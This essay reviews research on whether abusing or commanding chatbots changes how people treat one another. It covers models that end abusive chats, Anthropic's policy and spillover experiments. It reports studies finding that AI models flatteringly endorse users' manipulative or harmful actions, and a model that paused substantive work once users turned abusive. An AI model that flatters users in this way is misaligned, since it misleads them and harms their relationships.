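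Newer chatbots vary a great deal in how they handle abuse. For *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 48 scripted conversations with each of eight models in July 2026. In each conversation, a user with a harmless request becomes more abusive over five messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had said the conversation was over in 24 conversations, without ever mentioning the user's tone. Grok 4.5 kept doing substantive work in 44. Claude Fable 5 objected to the abuse in 47 and did further work in only seven, but it always offered to help later.

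The man with the chatbot may be learning that cruelty has no consequences, but that would depend on which model he uses. Grok 4.5 would usually keep helping him however he behaved, while Claude Fable 5 would usually object and pause its work. The experiment used scripts instead of human users, so it can't show whether a real person would become more polite.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models, Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a chat in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic explains in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that it did so mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI. The company was highly uncertain whether Claude is a moral patient, but considered the feature an easy precaution. Claude is supposed to use it only as a last resort, and not when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves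 or others.

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that the rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reports that Claude can end abusive conversations on Claude.ai and in the coding tool Claude Code. Ending conversations is the main means of enforcement. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. Goa adds that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat.

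Anthropic's policy of letting Claude end some chats is meant to protect Claude, but it could also protect people if cruelty to AI makes them crueler to one another. The effect would probably be small, because the policy covers only extreme cases and, when Anthropic introduced the feature, a user whose chat had ended could start a new one immediately.

Guingrich and Graziano would rather regulate how AI responds to abuse than punish the people who abuse it. This fits their account of carry-over, in which the AI's response is part of what the user learns. Regulating the AI's responses would also avoid the need to police what people type in private.

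It is less clear whether pushing back would calm users. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile message in the logs they studied were about twice as high after the chatbot refused something, even when they controlled for features such as conversation length. Many users of those sites were asking for sexual or forbidden material, so they may have been angry at not getting it rather than at being rebuked. Apologies did not seem to soothe people either. The word filter flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others, although a chatbot is most likely to apologize when it has just got something wrong.

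## Whether the treatment of AI carries over to people

Researchers have rarely assigned people to mistreat an AI and then measured how they treat other people. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) came closest in *How Human is AI?*, but they asked people to scold an AI rather than be cruel to it.

The participants, US employees who supervise others, used ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints. They then asked it whether the company should warn its customers. One group had to blame ChatGPT for its answers and tell it to feel ashamed. Other groups expressed anger at it, praised it or stayed neutral. Afterwards, everyone had to write an email, without AI, to Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a critical product test. To catch AI use, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they discarded the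 19 emails that contained it.

Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored higher for hostility than emails from people who had praised it (2.08 against 1.21) and expressed more disappointment. Bernays and colleagues conclude that the tone people take with ChatGPT carries over to other people. But they report differences only between the blame and praise groups. The neutral group did not differ significantly from either, so praise may have made people gentler with Jamie, rather than blame making them harsher. If practicing hostility were enough to make people more hostile, the group that expressed anger should also have been more hostile, but Bernays and colleagues report no such difference.

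The two situations were also very similar. Participants told an assistant that its work was shameful, and minutes later they had to answer a subordinate who had done bad work, so they may have kept up the same tone. Because they were instructed to blame ChatGPT, the result is weak evidence about people who choose to insult a chatbot regularly because they enjoy it.

### Talking to a machine instead of a person

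Most of the other experiments don't ask anyone to mistreat an AI. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) mainly varied what people believed about their partner. In two experiments with a total of 1,261 people, participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with GPT-4. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a person called Alex. Each then rated from 1 to 10 a caption that another participant had supposedly written ("Im bearly full!").

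People who thought they had worked with an AI gave ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation lower (*d* = 0.24). If the ratings are normally distributed, a random person from the AI group would rate more harshly than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Participants were more demanding and showed less positive feeling with the AI than with "Alex", but they were about equally polite to both. Tey and colleagues think the demanding attitude spilled over into the ratings. That is plausible, but the two groups differed in their beliefs as well as their behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that the behavior caused the harsher ratings. The experiment also had no group that worked alone, so the difference could have arisen because a few minutes of joking with Alex made people more generous than usual, not because the AI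 made anyone harsher.

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) found a similar pattern in two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simple program, which some of them thought was a person, and then ten rounds with a real person. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting, or betraying the other.

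In the second experiment, the odds that participants would cooperate with the new person were about 26% lower if they thought their first partner had been a bot. The first experiment found a larger drop, but participants who had played with a bot were also more likely to doubt that the new partner was real. Harrell and Traeger changed how they paired people in the second experiment, and that difference in suspicion disappeared.

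They also asked participants in the second experiment how much empathy they felt for their first partner. People felt less for a bot, and those who felt less later cooperated less with the human, which accounted for part of the effect. This looks a little like Kant's weakened sympathy. But participants answered before the first round, so their empathy was already lower before they had done anything to the bot.

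The closest thing to mistreatment in these games was exploiting a bot that always cooperated. Participants did this more readily than they exploited a supposed person who always cooperated. But Harrell and Traeger's analysis of the second game controlled for how each participant had behaved in the first. This was a sensible way to isolate the partner's influence, but it also removed the influence of the participant's own behavior, which is where a practice effect would appear. Their results therefore don't show whether exploiting bots makes people more exploitative.

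### Being treated badly by AI

Harrell and Traeger also varied how the first partner played. People gradually cooperated less with the next person after a partner that always defected than after one that chose at random. It made no significant difference whether they thought the defector was a bot or a human.

Here the participants were the ones being treated well or badly. Being cheated by a bot for ten rounds may make someone warier of strangers, which is different from becoming cruel by cheating a bot. The man's chatbot, which answers his insults mildly, is more like the partner that always cooperated. That partner made people more cooperative with the next person, at least for the first few rounds.

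AI also treated people unfairly in four other experiments, which Longoni ran with Raina Zexuan Zhang and others and describes in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025). An AI or a human gave each of the 2,425 participants an unfairly small share of money or time. The participant then decided whether to punish a different human who had treated someone else unfairly. Participants were less likely to do so if an AI had shortchanged them than if a human had.

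Longoni calls this "AI-induced indifference" and suggests that people blame AI less for unfair decisions, which dulls their response to later injustice. The difference could also arise because people punish more readily when another human has just made them angry. Harrell and Traeger point out that no group dealt with a fair AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Either way, declining to punish a wrongdoer is not cruelty, and no participant had mistreated the AI.

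### When machines seem more human

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill studied people who had only watched or read about machines. LSE reports that participants who saw robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more likely to support inhumane working conditions, such as housing employees in capsule dormitories or replacing their meals with shakes. In another experiment, exposure to emotionally intelligent AI made people less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating employees.

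Kim and McGill explain this as assimilation. When a machine seems to share people's emotional abilities, observers see humans and machines as more alike, so humans seem more like machines. The effect reversed when the machine was very different from people. PsyPost describes an experiment with 451 participants in which people seemed more human next to robots said to have infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision.

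Encouraging people to see AI as more humanlike might make them gentler with AI and, through practice, with each other. But if Kim and McGill are right, the same change in perception could lower people's regard for humans, even if everyone treated the machines kindly. LSE advises companies to emphasize how AI differs from humans and to remind customers when they are dealing with a real person.

However, the experiments don't show that people should see AI as less conscious. A dancing robot may suggest emotion without persuading anyone that it can suffer. Participants also only gave their opinions of working conditions and employers, and the experiments didn't test whether they would mistreat an actual worker.

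### Children, parents and companion apps

The evidence from ordinary life is mixed. Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks, interviewing them and listening to recordings. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the study found that children often carried the aggressive tone of their loud commands into conversations with friends and family. One parent said that her son shouted when she didn't listen because he expected her to respond to shouting as Google did. She may be right, but children also shout at their parents for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group of families without voice assistants. Burton and Gaskin, who studied 274 adults, found no sign that digital assistants were making them ruder.

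In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) observed children using a habit they had learned from a machine with people. They taught 22 children aged five to ten that they could say "bungo" to speed up a talking character on a tablet when it slowed down. Then a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher each began to speak very slowly, and parents repeated the slow speech at home.

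| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children had picked up a habit from a machine, but they were selective about where they used it. Most used the word matter-of-factly with the machines but playfully with their parents, and several parents described it as an inside joke. Most waited politely for the researcher to finish, perhaps because they did not like to correct an adult they didn't know.

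In their 2024 review, Guingrich and Graziano cite this study as evidence for practice effects, including the claim that speaking aggressively to home assistants makes children more aggressive toward people. The study doesn't support that claim, because "Bungo" is not an insult, no child had to be aggressive to the characters, and Hiniker and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone became more aggressive.

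In a later, longer test, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the same two psychologists assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health (for example, whether people felt they belonged in their community) or how people said the activity had affected their relationships.

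This result is evidence against large effects from ordinary use, but it can't rule out small ones. By a standard calculation, the trial, with about 78 people in each group, had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Tey and colleagues found. Participants could talk to Replika however they liked, and the researchers did not measure cruelty, so the trial doesn't show what happens to people who abuse a chatbot.

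People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, and more positively. This fits Guingrich and Graziano's theory that carry-over depends on perceiving a mind. But they did not randomly assign people to see Replika that way, and seeing it as humanlike was unrelated to scores on the separate social health scale. A weaker correlation also appeared among people who played word games, so some participants may give higher ratings to everything, including how humanlike a word game is.

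### People who abuse both

*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) examined people who had tweeted at Bina48 and Sophia, two robots with Twitter accounts, along with 2,000 of their other tweets. Those who abused the robots were also more abusive in general. The researchers attributed this to differences between individuals, which would make abuse of robots a sign of bad character rather than a cause of it.

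Abuse of AI may be hard to interpret even as a sign of character. Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, asked 289 people how often they had bullied others, been bullied, or abused a conversational AI, for example by calling it names. People who had both bullied and been bullied reported the most abuse of AI. Having bullied others did not by itself predict it. Pál and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether the abuse of AI came before or after the bullying. Reported abuse was also rare, with an average score of 7.9 on a scale that starts at 6.

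### Venting and violent games

None of these studies tests whether insulting a chatbot relieves anger and spares other people. The best evidence comes from older research on venting. In an experiment that Guingrich and Graziano cite, Brad Bushman (2002) had angry participants hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had provoked them. These participants were angrier afterward than people who had done nothing, and more aggressive when they could blast that person with loud noise.

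Research on venting suggests that abusing a chatbot as therapy is unlikely to bring relief. Guingrich and Graziano go further and infer that bullying a chatbot would only increase aggression toward people. But Luria's machines, unlike a punching bag, are meant to react to blows, and a chatbot might also distract an angry user or talk him down. Nobody has tested whether venting on a machine that seems to suffer brings relief.

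There is much more evidence about simulated cruelty from studies of violent video games. Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played more violent games became slightly more physically aggressive, with a standardized effect of about 0.08 after adjusting for other factors. Drummond and colleagues (2020) combined 28 such studies, found a correlation of about 0.06 and considered it too small to matter. The two teams disagree more about how to interpret the effect than about its size. Neither found that players became less aggressive, as would be expected if violent games relieved aggression.

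Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, cite violent games as a reason to doubt that cruelty to AI carries over to people. They argue that researchers have largely revised their earlier fears about such games, and that there is little evidence that people who abuse AI assistants treat other people the same way. They add that some insults to AI assistants may be playful.

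The comparison with violent games is useful but may understate the risk from chatbots. Pressing a button to shoot a character is very unlike shooting someone, whereas typing an insult to a chatbot is almost the same act as typing it to a colleague. Lima and Morisseau note that people now often talk to each other through interfaces that closely resemble the ones they use for AI. But many players spend hours a day on violent games, and if all that practice has such a small effect, a few insults to a chatbot may not do much either.

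### Habits of command

Perhaps ordinary use of chatbots is more worrying than cruelty to them. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger comes from efficient exchanges, in which people give short commands, skip the courtesies and get instant, agreeable answers. Over time, people may come to expect the same from one another and become impatient when a colleague wants a reason or an apology. They call this "norm leakage".

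On this account, someone who orders a chatbot around all day could become harder to work with, even if they never insult it. The effect on each person might be small, but far more people would be at risk than if only abuse carried over.

Norm leakage fits the results of Tey and colleagues better than the depravity claim does, because their participants were demanding with the AI but no less polite. However, Tey and colleagues measured that demanding style only in the conversation with the AI. The later harshness was in how participants rated a caption, so the experiment doesn't show that people began ordering one another around.

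Gu and colleagues present no new data and acknowledge that nobody knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. They also note that messaging apps had already made communication more abrupt. They suggest testing their idea by tracking people's use of AI alongside the language they use with others. Such a study could also compare people who abuse chatbots with people who only give them commands, which would help separate norm leakage from the effects of cruelty.

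They also think that flattery makes the problem worse, because a chatbot that agrees with everything rewards curt and selfish requests. But flattery could damage relationships even if it had no effect on how people treat AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which was published in *Science* in 2026, examined this possibility. According to Gu and colleagues, it found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulative or harmful behavior.

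Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that advice from a flattering chatbot can make people less likely to apologize and surer that they were right. In one experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a comparison chatbot, and they didn't have to mistreat either one. The comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user as in the wrong, though politely, so some of the difference may be due to its criticism.

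The effects may also build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one, people talked to an assigned AI every other day for three weeks while a control group used none. Someone who finds friends and family more tiring after weeks of flattery may treat them worse without ever having insulted a chatbot. A researcher who found that heavy users of companion apps were unkind to their families could therefore easily blame the users' cruelty to the AI when the cause was the AI's flattery.
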